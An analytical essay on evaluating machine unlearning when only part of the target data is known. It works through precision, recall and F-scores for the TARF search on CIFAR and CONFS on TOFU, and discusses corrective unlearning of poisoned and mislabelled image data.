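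If the engineer doesn't know the number of hidden classes, precision and recall can differ, and how a researcher averages them starts to matter. Suppose one search selects three classes, all correct, and another selects 30, three of them correct. The average of the two precisions is 55 percent. Pooling the selections gives 6 correct out of 33, or 18 percent. The average reflects how well a typical request went, while the search that selected too many classes dominates the pooled figure.

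### Scoring a selection of images

When the search selects individual images, wrongly selecting even a small share of the 47,500 images outside the concept can greatly lower precision. Suppose a search finds 90 percent of the 1,500 hidden images and wrongly selects 5 percent of the images outside the concept. It selects 1,350 correct images and 2,375 wrong ones, so its precision is 1,350 out of 3,725, or about 36 percent.

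The general formula is

precision = (r × 1,500) / (r × 1,500 + f × 47,500)

where r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated images that the search wrongly selects. The next table keeps recall at 90 percent and changes only f.

| False-positive rate | Wrong images selected | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2,375 | 36% |
| 1% | 475 | 74% |
| 0.3% | about 143 | 90% |
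| 0.1% | about 48 | 97% |

A false-positive rate of 5 percent is too high for 90 percent precision, which requires the search to wrongly select no more than about one unrelated image in 300. Plain accuracy is misleading here. The search with 36 percent precision found most of the hidden images, but it classifies only 95 percent of the 49,000 images correctly, compared with 97 percent for selecting nothing.

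The formula for the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average is. Selecting all 49,000 images would give an ordinary average of 52 percent but an F1 of only 6 percent.

F1 gives a missed image and a wrongly selected one the same weight, which may not suit a forgetting request. A requester concerned about privacy may care much more about missed images. The F2 score gives recall more weight:

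F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

| Search | Found | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 1,350 | 2,375 | 36% | 90% | 52% | 69% |
| Narrow | 900 | 300 | 75% | 60% | 67% | 63% |

The narrow search has the better F1 and the broad search has the better F2, so a researcher should choose which score to use before seeing the results, or report precision and recall.

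Overall recall doesn't show which images a search missed. A search that finds 1,000 of the 1,500 hidden images might have missed a third of each class, or found every baby and woman but no men. Recall is 67 percent either way, so it is worth calculating for each hidden class separately.

An engineer with a real request has no list of the correct images and would have to estimate precision and recall by looking at samples. Precision is fairly easy to estimate. If the engineer checks 200 random images from the broad search's selection, the estimate will usually be within about seven percentage points of the true figure.

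Recall is much harder to measure, because the 150 missed images are scattered among 45,275 unselected ones. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about three of them, but could plausibly contain none or seven, so the engineer's estimate of recall could be anywhere from about 81 to 100 percent. Sampling just below the cut-off would find more of the missed images, but not those that the search ranked near the bottom.

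### What the TARF experiments measured

In the preprint's appendix, Zhu and colleagues tested the search on all 20 superclasses. For each, they applied gradient ascent to two of its classes and plotted the ten classes whose accuracy changed most. The search failed to identify some of the target concepts, which is why they warn about "aquatic mammals" and "fish".

They don't convert these plots into precision or recall. It is also easier for a class to rank in the top ten than to be selected by the method, which would take only three classes. The plots also mark the two given classes, which probably occupy two of the ten places. If so, a random ranking would put at least one of the three hidden classes in the other eight places 23 percent of the time. One hit is therefore weak evidence that the search works, but three would be strong evidence, because a random ranking would place all three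 there only about once in 2,700 times.

"Aquatic mammals" and "fish" probably fail because some animals in each group resemble animals in the other. A search that starts from dolphins and whales could easily rank sharks above beavers, and one that starts from sharks and rays might return dolphins before aquarium fish.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that such superclasses aren't suitable for constructing unlearning requests. This seems wrong for "fish", an ordinary concept that someone could easily ask a company to remove. Leaving out the requests on which a search fails would make the search look more reliable than it is.

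Success on "people", the superclass used in the main experiments, may not be typical of the other 19 superclasses. The preprint describes "boy" and "girl" as randomly sampled, but two random classes share a superclass only about 4 percent of the time. The researchers presumably chose the superclass first, and they don't explain why they chose "people".

Even without a table of scores, the low final accuracy on "people" indicated that the search had found every hidden class. The table below applies the same reasoning to other tasks in the preprint. Its last column is based on the assumption that the model would recognise nearly every image in a missed class.

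| Target concept | Classes supplied | Classes to find | Accuracy on target set after TARF | Expected accuracy with one class missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2 | 3 | 0.29% | about 20% |
| Seven similar classes | 2 | 5 | 0.00% | about 14% |
| Seven similar classes | 3 | 4 | 0.00% | about 14% |
| Vehicle (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 1 | 0.05% | about 50% |

The search must have found every hidden class in all four tasks. If it also selected the correct number of classes, as the method assumes, precision was 100 percent too.

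This is good evidence that the ranking can work, but the tests were favourable. Zhu and colleagues grouped the seven classes because they had similar features, and the search relies on that similarity. In the CIFAR-10 task, the search had to pick one class out of nine, so a random guess would have been right 11 percent of the time.

In the ICLR version, Zhu and colleagues report a Gap of 0.21 points for the "people" request. Gap averages four differences, so none can exceed 0.84 points, and the model's accuracy on people must have been below 1 percent. The Gap of 1.23 points for "vehicle" similarly limits accuracy on that target to less than 5 percent. In both tasks, the search must again have found every hidden class.

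The ICLR version also adds a target-mismatch test on ImageNet-1K, in which the model has to forget three classes of fish. According to a summary of the paper, the Gap was satisfactory, which is encouraging because "fish" was one of the difficult groups in CIFAR-100. However, ImageNet-1K has many more than three classes of fish, including several sharks and rays. If the target set contained only three, the test covered only part of the concept.

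No precision or recall figures for this search on CIFAR-100 seem to have appeared since the preprint. The ICLR slides explain how the search works but do not evaluate it, and the code page gives commands for running the experiments but no identification results.

The image-wise version has even less supporting evidence. For the Stable Diffusion demonstration, Zhu and colleagues show only sample pictures for two prompts, one for the tench and one for the English springer, a breed of dog. These pictures can show whether the model still generates a tench, but not how many of the hidden training images the search found or how many unrelated images it selected.

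### Whether the answer key is right

Returning images that the requester would have wanted can also lower a search's precision. The CIFAR-10 pairs make this especially likely, because Zhu and colleagues left ships and airplanes out of "vehicle" and paired them with horses and birds.

If "automobile" is the given class, the official key accepts only "truck" as correct. A search that returned trucks, ships and airplanes would have a precision of 33 percent, although all three are vehicles. A search that returned only trucks, like the reported success on "vehicle", would have perfect scores but leave 10,000 training images of ships and airplanes in the data.

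The pairs make more sense as labels for a model than as forgetting requests, since nobody is likely to ask a company to forget horses and ships together. The researchers paired every class because they needed five superclasses for the data-mismatch and model-mismatch experiments.

CIFAR-100's official groups divide vehicles in two. "Vehicles 1" contains bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains, and "Vehicles 2" contains lawn-mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. Suppose the requester supplies buses and trains, and the engineer knows that the official key has three hidden classes.

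| Classes returned | Precision and recall for "vehicles 1" | Precision for all vehicles | Recall for all vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle, motorcycle, pickup truck | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| Pickup truck, streetcar, tractor | 33% | 100% | 38% |

Under the official key, the first search scores perfectly and the second scores poorly. If the requester meant "vehicles", the two searches are equally good, and each misses five of the eight hidden classes. Streetcars look more like buses and trains than bicycles do, so we should expect a similarity search to return streetcars. The second search's low score would reflect how Krizhevsky divided the classes between the two groups.

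Some groups are also unlikely targets for a request. For example, "non-insect invertebrates" groups crabs, lobsters, snails, spiders and worms together partly because they are not insects. "Trees" is a natural concept, but the class "forest" belongs to "large natural outdoor scenes", so if a search for trees selected the 500 forest photographs, the key would count them all as mistakes.

One remedy is to mark borderline classes before the test and leave them out of the count. Suppose the requester supplies oaks and pines, and the search returns palms, willows and forests. Precision against the official labels is 67 percent. Leaving out "forest" raises it to 100 percent, while recall stays at 67 percent because the search missed maples. A researcher could also score every search against a narrow answer key and a broad one. A large difference between the two scores would show that the result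 depends on what the requester meant.

Borderline images within unrelated classes are harder to deal with. Suppose that 1 percent of the 47,500 images outside "people" show a person, such as someone riding a bicycle. That would add 475 images to the 1,500 in the official key. A perfect image-wise search would select all 1,975 but have a precision of only 76 percent under the official key. A class-wise search that returned just babies, men and women would have perfect precision and recall under that key, but a true recall of 76 percent. The less complete search would therefore score higher on the official labels. People would have to look at the images to check this, since the labels don't record who else is in a photograph.

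### A study that reports the scores, for text

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured precision, recall and F1 for the set of facts that a language model should forget. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each one. The model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, had been trained on these pairs and had to forget 20 of the authors. The 400 pairs about those authors were the answer key, or "gold standard".

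In their setting, the engineer can't see the training data, so there is no pool of examples to search. Their method, CONFS, instead gets the examples from the model:

1. Ask the model to list everything it remembers about the person.
2. Split the list into single facts, and ask for further details, such as the year in which a book appeared.
3. Turn each fact into a question and an answer.
4. Ask the model each question five times, and discard the pair if the new answers contradict the original one too often.

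Scoring is harder than on CIFAR-100 because the generated questions rarely use the same words as the gold ones. For each question-answer pair, Kim and colleagues retrieved the three most similar pairs about the same author and asked another language model, GPT-4o, whether any stated the same fact. Both the attribute and its value had to match.

Kim and colleagues also compared the gold set with itself. The score was 0.983 instead of 1, and they treat this as the highest score any method could realistically reach. The test is easy for the judge, however, because every pair has an exact copy in the other set, and the judge probably makes more mistakes with paraphrases. The researchers inspected the gold pairs scored as missed and found that the judge had applied the rule correctly, but they don't report a similar check on the pairs it accepted.

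The table shows their results in percent. "Free recall" means prompting a language model for factual questions and answers about the author, and "RWKU-style" means questioning the model with an earlier benchmark's method.

| Forget set | Pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold standard, compared with itself | 400 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Free recall | 392 | 9.4 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
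| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 25.8 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| CONFS without further details or filtering | 634 | 17.8 | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| CONFS without filtering | 757 | 22.7 | 37.5 | 28.3 |
| CONFS | 300 | 43.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 |

Filtering removed 457 of the 757 pairs and nearly doubled precision. Recall rose by about one gold pair out of 400, even though removing pairs can't add facts. The rise could be noise in the judge's decisions. It could also come from the retrieval step, which gives the judge only three candidates. Removing irrelevant pairs can move a correct pair from fourth place into the top three.

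On CIFAR-100, precision and recall count the same correct images, so they are equal when the selection is the same size as the target set. For generated pairs, they can differ even when the sizes match, because one generated pair can match several gold pairs that mention the same fact, and several generated pairs can match one gold pair. Free recall produced 392 pairs, almost the same number as the gold set, but its recall was nearly twice its precision.

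Repetition explains much of the RWKU-style result. Based on the set's precision and recall, about 1,030 of its 4,000 pairs matched a gold pair, but they covered only about 63 of the 400 gold pairs. Judged by precision alone, this set would look better than unfiltered CONFS, which covered 150 gold pairs.

Kim and colleagues argue that their F1 of 40.2 percent understates how much CONFS found. A gold answer may combine several facts, and a single generated pair has to cover all of them to count as a match. In more than half of the missed gold pairs, at least one of the facts appeared in the generated set. If those pairs counted as found, recall would rise from 38 percent to about 69 percent.

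That would be too generous, as their own examples show. One gold answer gives an author's full name and his birthplace, Dhaka, Bangladesh. CONFS produced a question about the city where he "is located", with the answer Dhaka. Being located in a city isn't the same as being born there, so the pair would be wrong even if the gold answer contained only one fact. The true recall is probably somewhere between the two figures.

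The gold set also differs from what CONFS is designed to find. Kim and colleagues want to remove whatever the model consistently repeats about a person, even when it is false. A false claim can't match the gold set, so including it lowers precision even though CONFS is designed to find it.

The filter also has a threshold. Kim and colleagues chose it after comparing three settings against the answer key, which an engineer handling a real request wouldn't have. The choice made little difference, since F1 stayed between 38.0 and 40.2 percent across the three settings. TARF is much more sensitive to its cut-off. Even with a perfect ranking, selecting five classes for the "people" request when only three are hidden would lower F1 from 100 to 75 percent.

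## What missed and wrongly chosen examples do to the unlearned model

How much a missed or wrongly selected example harms the unlearned model depends mainly on the model's labels and on whether the errors affect whole classes or scattered images.

### Missed classes with labels of their own

In the target-mismatch experiments, Zhu and colleagues gave every method only the "boy" and "girl" classes when the concept to forget was "people" on CIFAR-100, and only "automobile" when it was "vehicle" on CIFAR-10. Only TARF searches for the concept's remaining classes, so the other methods' results show what happens when recall of those classes is zero.

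The table shows the preprint's ResNet-18 results, with accuracy in percent and Gap in points. The TARF row shows averages over repeated runs, and the other rows come from the main results. "L1-sparse" is fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Influence unlearning estimates what the weights would have been without the given examples and shifts the weights towards that estimate. Boundary shrink relabels each given image with the closest wrong class and trains on the new labels.

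| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy on vehicles | Gap | CIFAR-100, accuracy on people | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 50.43 | 25.78 | 58.18 | 28.54 |
| Random labels | 51.25 | 24.95 | 58.89 | 28.81 |
| L1-sparse | 49.47 | 27.26 | 46.97 | 29.33 |
| SalUn | 46.63 | 25.38 | 41.69 | 27.35 |
| SCRUB | 43.57 | 62.62 | 59.64 | 29.90 |
| Boundary shrink | 53.62 | 26.62 | 40.44 | 15.20 |
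| Influence unlearning | 44.51 | 27.29 | 30.62 | 42.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.82 | 20.80 | 21.38 | 8.86 |
| TARF | 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The preprint lists 59.64 for SalUn on CIFAR-100, the same value as for SCRUB. This must be a copying error, because SalUn's reported Gap is consistent only with 41.69, so the table uses that value.

Many of these accuracies are close to 50 percent on CIFAR-10 and 60 percent on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the target set is a weighted average:

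accuracy on target set = s × accuracy on given examples + (1 − s) × accuracy on hidden examples

Here, s is the share of the target set that the requester supplied, which is 0.4 for "people" and 0.5 for "vehicle". A method that erases the given classes and leaves the hidden ones alone will score about 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60 percent on people and 50 percent on vehicles.

The formula can also be rearranged to find a model's accuracy on the missed examples. Zhu and colleagues scored the same unlearned models on the conventional task, where the target is only boys and girls, which gives their accuracy on the given examples. The fine-tuned model recognised 0.67 percent of the boys and girls and 58.18 percent of all people, so its accuracy on babies, men and women was (58.18 − 0.4 × 0.67) / 0.6, or 96.5 percent. The next table repeats this calculation for the other methods on CIFAR-100.

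| Method | Accuracy on hidden examples (calculated) | Accuracy on retain set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCRUB | 99.4 | 99.99 |
| Random labels | 97.5 | 96.05 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.5 | 96.32 |
| L1-sparse | 78.3 | 82.11 |
| SalUn | 69.5 | 75.52 |
| Boundary shrink | 58.8 | 98.32 |
| Influence unlearning | 51.0 | 37.19 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.7 | 96.64 |

The first three methods treated a photograph of a baby like any other retained image. Models unlearned with L1-sparse and SalUn appear to forget more of the target, but they also recognised far fewer other images, so most of the apparent forgetting is general damage. Influence unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set even more than on the hidden examples.

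Only gradient ascent and boundary shrink affected the hidden classes much more than the rest. Gradient ascent never trains on the hidden examples, so nothing repairs the damage that spreads to them from boys and girls. Boundary shrink probably gives many of the boys labels such as "man" or "baby", which would blur the boundaries of the hidden classes.

How far ascent spreads depends on the concept. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 81 percent on trucks after ascent on automobiles, so ascent harmed accuracy on trucks much less than on babies. The spread also depends on when the engineer stops. The commands that Zhu and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 run gradient ascent for five epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with ten epochs at 0.01 for fine-tuning. A longer run would probably lower accuracy on the hidden classes further and do increasing damage to everything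 else.

If a method handles the given examples perfectly and ignores the hidden ones, it misses the reference by about the hidden share on two of the four measures, target-set accuracy and membership inference. Averaged over all four measures, this gives a Gap of about half the hidden share, or 30 points for "people" and 25 for "vehicle". Fine-tuning's Gap is close to these values in both cases.

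SCRUB's Gap of 62.62 on CIFAR-10 doesn't fit the rule because that model had collapsed, correctly classifying only 3.64 percent of the retain set. In the ICLR version, Zhu and colleagues report a Gap of 25.53, almost exactly what the rule predicts.

The same reasoning shows what a partly successful search would achieve on the "people" request.

| Hidden classes missed | Accuracy on people | Gap |
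| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | about 60% | about 30 |
| 2 | about 40% | about 20 |
| 1 | about 20% | about 10 |
| 0 | about 0% | about 0 |

Each class found therefore brings the same improvement, and a search that finds two of the three is still well worth running.

### Missed classes that share a label

Missed examples do more harm under data mismatch. The given images are the same, but the model has only the superclass labels, so it keeps learning the label "people" from a missed photograph of a man.

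Even exact retraining achieves very little if the engineer removes only the given examples. Boys and girls are 40 percent of the target set for people, and the model retrained without them still recognised 88.22 percent of them as people. If it also recognised about 98.5 percent of the hidden examples, its accuracy on all people would be 0.4 × 88.22 + 0.6 × 98.5, or about 94 percent, which is only a few points lower than before. For vehicles, where the given examples are half of the target set, the same calculation gives about 94 percent.

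| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy on vehicles | Gap | CIFAR-100, accuracy on people | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 96.79 | 48.41 | 82.62 | 37.15 |
| Random labels | 76.47 | 33.04 | 89.78 | 30.49 |
| L1-sparse | 95.76 | 48.99 | 84.53 | 46.45 |
| SalUn | 51.77 | 24.75 | 72.93 | 36.89 |
| SCRUB | 59.46 | 62.35 | 0.00 | 39.29 |
| Boundary shrink | 16.70 | 22.37 | 15.38 | 6.76 |
| Influence unlearning | 22.84 | 11.08 | 31.51 | 11.46 |
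| Gradient ascent | 8.69 | 5.89 | 6.00 | 2.43 |
| TARF | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.61 |

Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 varied a lot between runs. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 90.79 percent with a standard deviation of 8.18, so the 82.62 percent in the table is one of the better results.

The SCRUB model that scored zero on CIFAR-100 recognised only 11.61 percent of the retain set, so the zero is weak evidence of successful forgetting. The ICLR version reports SCRUB Gaps of 46.76 on CIFAR-10 and 45.54 on CIFAR-100. A model retrained on everything except the given examples would have a Gap of about 46 on either dataset, assuming the membership attack identified nearly all the hidden examples as training images. With better settings, then, SCRUB probably imitated retraining, as its designers intended, but on the wrong split.

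Gradient ascent does far better here than in target mismatch. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to entangled features. The shared label also makes the losses rise together. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the hidden examples fell to about 5 percent, compared with 35 percent when they had separate labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on trucks fell to about 12 percent, compared with 81 percent.

The search is still worth doing because the hidden images remain in the training data, labeled "people", and the next routine round of fine-tuning would probably bring the category back. Low accuracy may also overstate how much the model has forgotten. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (2026) reports that many methods for unlearning a class pass the standard tests but leave subtle traces of it in the model.

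### Scattered misses and poisoned data

An image-wise search would probably miss some images of every hidden class. Suppose it misses 100 babies, 100 men and 100 women. These 300 images make up 12 percent of the target set, but accuracy on people could be much higher, because a model can learn enough from 100 photographs of babies to recognise many of the 400 that the engineer removed.

The closest evidence on this comes from corrupted training data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, asked what a developer can do after finding only part of it. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in two ways:

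- **Poisoning.** They whitened a small patch in the bottom right corner of 500 images, 1 percent of the training data, and changed the labels of those images to class zero. A model trained on them tends to answer "class zero" whenever it sees the patch.
- **Confusion.** They chose two similar classes, cats and dogs or maples and oaks, and swapped the labels on half the images of each.

They then gave each unlearning method between 10 and 100 percent of the corrupted images, in steps of ten, and measured accuracy on new images of the affected kind.

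On poisoned data, retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the developer had found at least 80 percent of the poisoned images. The hundred or so still in the data were enough to preserve the whole effect of the poisoning. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2 percent of the data. With confused labels, however, the results of retraining improved steadily as the developer identified more of them.

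The exception at the time was Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the given examples than to the remaining data. It did not help with confused labels, but it removed the poison with only 10 percent of the corrupted images identified. Doing so lowered accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points on CIFAR-100.

Goel and colleagues trace the difference to how the model stores each effect. In the poisoned model, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the identified images as to the rest, while no weight in the confused model reached 200 times. A method that shrinks a few exceptional weights can remove a link between a white patch and a label, but it has far fewer such weights to shrink when the effect is spread across the network.

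*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen et al., 2026) repeated these tests with a new method called RELOAD. It takes the gradient of the loss over the whole training set, saved at the end of training, and subtracts the gradient over the remaining data, which leaves the gradient over the given examples. RELOAD then takes one ascent step in that direction, resets the weights most closely tied to those examples, and fine-tunes on the remaining data.

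On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD restored high accuracy at every tested share of identified images, even when the developer had found only ten. Newatia and colleagues report that it also worked in their other corrective tests with less than 80 percent identified. So the limits in the 2024 result apply to retraining and the methods that imitate it, but not to all unlearning methods.

The ranking of methods isn't settled, however. On poisoned CIFAR-100 data, RELOAD did worse than Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the given examples and needs much more computation. Goel and colleagues had found that Bad Teacher performed poorly on both kinds of corruption.

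#### How far this applies to concepts

The most important difference is how the examples were found. Goel and colleagues assume that the identified images are a random sample of the corrupted ones, as they would be if a developer had carefully inspected a random part of the data. Ten poisoned images then show the same white patch as the other 90. The examples given for "people", however, leave out three whole classes, so RELOAD's success with a 10 percent sample is weak evidence about how it would handle that request.

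A concept such as "people" also resembles the confused labels more than the poison, because no small patch of pixels defines a person. Selective Synaptic Dampening failed on confused labels, and a method that relies on a few exceptional weights might fail on "people" for the same reason.

Removing corrupted data and forgetting a concept also have different aims. Corrupted images have a correct label, and removing the corruption should improve the model. On a set of medical scans with only two labels, SCRUB worked even when the developer had found few of the poisoned images, because moving away from the wrong label left only the right one. But a model that has forgotten people has no correct label for a photograph of a man.

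The warning about retraining does seem to carry over. In data mismatch, removing 40 percent of the target set hardly changes what the model recognises, much as removing half the poison changes nothing. In target mismatch, the benefit grows with each class found, which is closer to the result for confused labels. A partial search should therefore help if the hidden classes have their own labels, but should help little if they share one.

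### Wrongly chosen examples

Goel and colleagues leave false positives (clean images mistaken for corrupted ones) to later work. The likely effect for whole classes is easy to work out from the CIFAR-100 figures.

Suppose a search finds babies, men and women but also selects chimpanzees. Leaving a class out of training is enough to erase it from a model with 100 labels, since fine-tuning alone reduced accuracy on boys and girls to 0.67 percent. The model would therefore misclassify nearly all the chimpanzees. But chimpanzees are only one of the 95 classes in the retain set, so average accuracy on that set would fall by about one point, from 97.85 to 96.8 percent.

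Wrongly forgetting the chimpanzees would add only 0.45 points to the Gap, because accuracy would be about 1.0 point too low on the retain set and about 0.8 too low on test images. Missing one hidden class adds about 10 points, so a missed class counts more than 20 times as much in the Gap as a wrongly forgotten one. That ratio might suit some requesters, but it is a by-product of averaging one measure over five classes and another over 95. Reporting the lowest accuracy of any retained class would reveal the loss of the chimpanzees.

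With superclass labels, the model might still recognise chimpanzees as "large omnivores and herbivores", as the retrained model recognised most boys and girls as people. But Cheng and colleagues' retrained model misclassified most aquarium fish, so superclass labels don't reliably protect against misclassification.

Wrong selections do much less harm when they are scattered across classes than when they are concentrated in a few. The broad search in the previous section wrongly selected 2,375 images. If these were spread evenly over the 95 classes, each class would lose 25 of its 500 images, and removing them would hardly affect the model. But the same number could cover almost five whole classes. A similarity search tends to wrongly select images that resemble the target, so the engineer should count the wrong selections by class.

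The harm also depends on what the engineer does with the selected examples. In their target-mismatch ablation, Zhu and colleagues preferred dropping these examples to running gradient ascent on them, because dropping them damages less of what the model has learned.

This makes sense given how well a model forgets a class that is left out of fine-tuning. Ascent on babies, men and women adds little forgetting, and some of the damage spreads to similar classes that the model should keep. Dropping is also more cautious when the selection might be wrong, because if the engineer discovers the mistake about chimpanzees, putting their images back into training should restore the class fairly quickly.

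The ablation doesn't cover data mismatch, where dropping the selected examples would be less dependable. If the selection misses some of the men, their shared label can help the model retain the concept "people", and ascent on the selected examples might help counteract that.

### Weighing the two errors

Suppose the engineer can estimate the probability p that an image belongs to the target set. If missing a target image costs M and wrongly removing another image costs W, the engineer should select the image when

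p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as p > W / (M + W). If a miss is nine times as costly as a wrong removal, the engineer should select every image with more than a 10 percent chance of belonging. If the two cost the same, the cut-off is 50 percent.

The loss-change score isn't a probability, but an engineer can compare whole searches in the same way. The broad search from the previous section misses 450 fewer examples than the narrow one but wrongly chooses 2,075 more, so it is better if a missed example does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a wrongly chosen one.

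When a privacy request misses a photograph, the company is still training on something it agreed to remove. That is a failure even if it doesn't show up in the model's accuracy. Wrongly dropping a few hundred photographs of other people usually does much less harm. The engineer should therefore favour recall, excluding doubtful images from training straight away but deleting the files only after someone has looked at them.

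Safety requests are about what the model can still do, so counting missed images can be misleading. A developer who found 70 percent of the poisoned images and retrained without them would have gained nothing. Either recall has to be very high or the unlearning method has to work from a partial set, and in both cases the engineer should test for the unwanted behaviour directly. Wrongly chosen images matter more here than in a privacy request if they cover a whole neighbouring class that people rely on.

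When the aim is to improve the model by removing bad data, the harm from missing a bad example is much closer to the harm from removing a good one. For mislabelled images, finding only some of them already helps, as the steady gains on cats and dogs showed, but removing good images by mistake works against the purpose of the request. A cut-off near 50 percent is reasonable, and for images near it, correcting the label is often better than removing the image.
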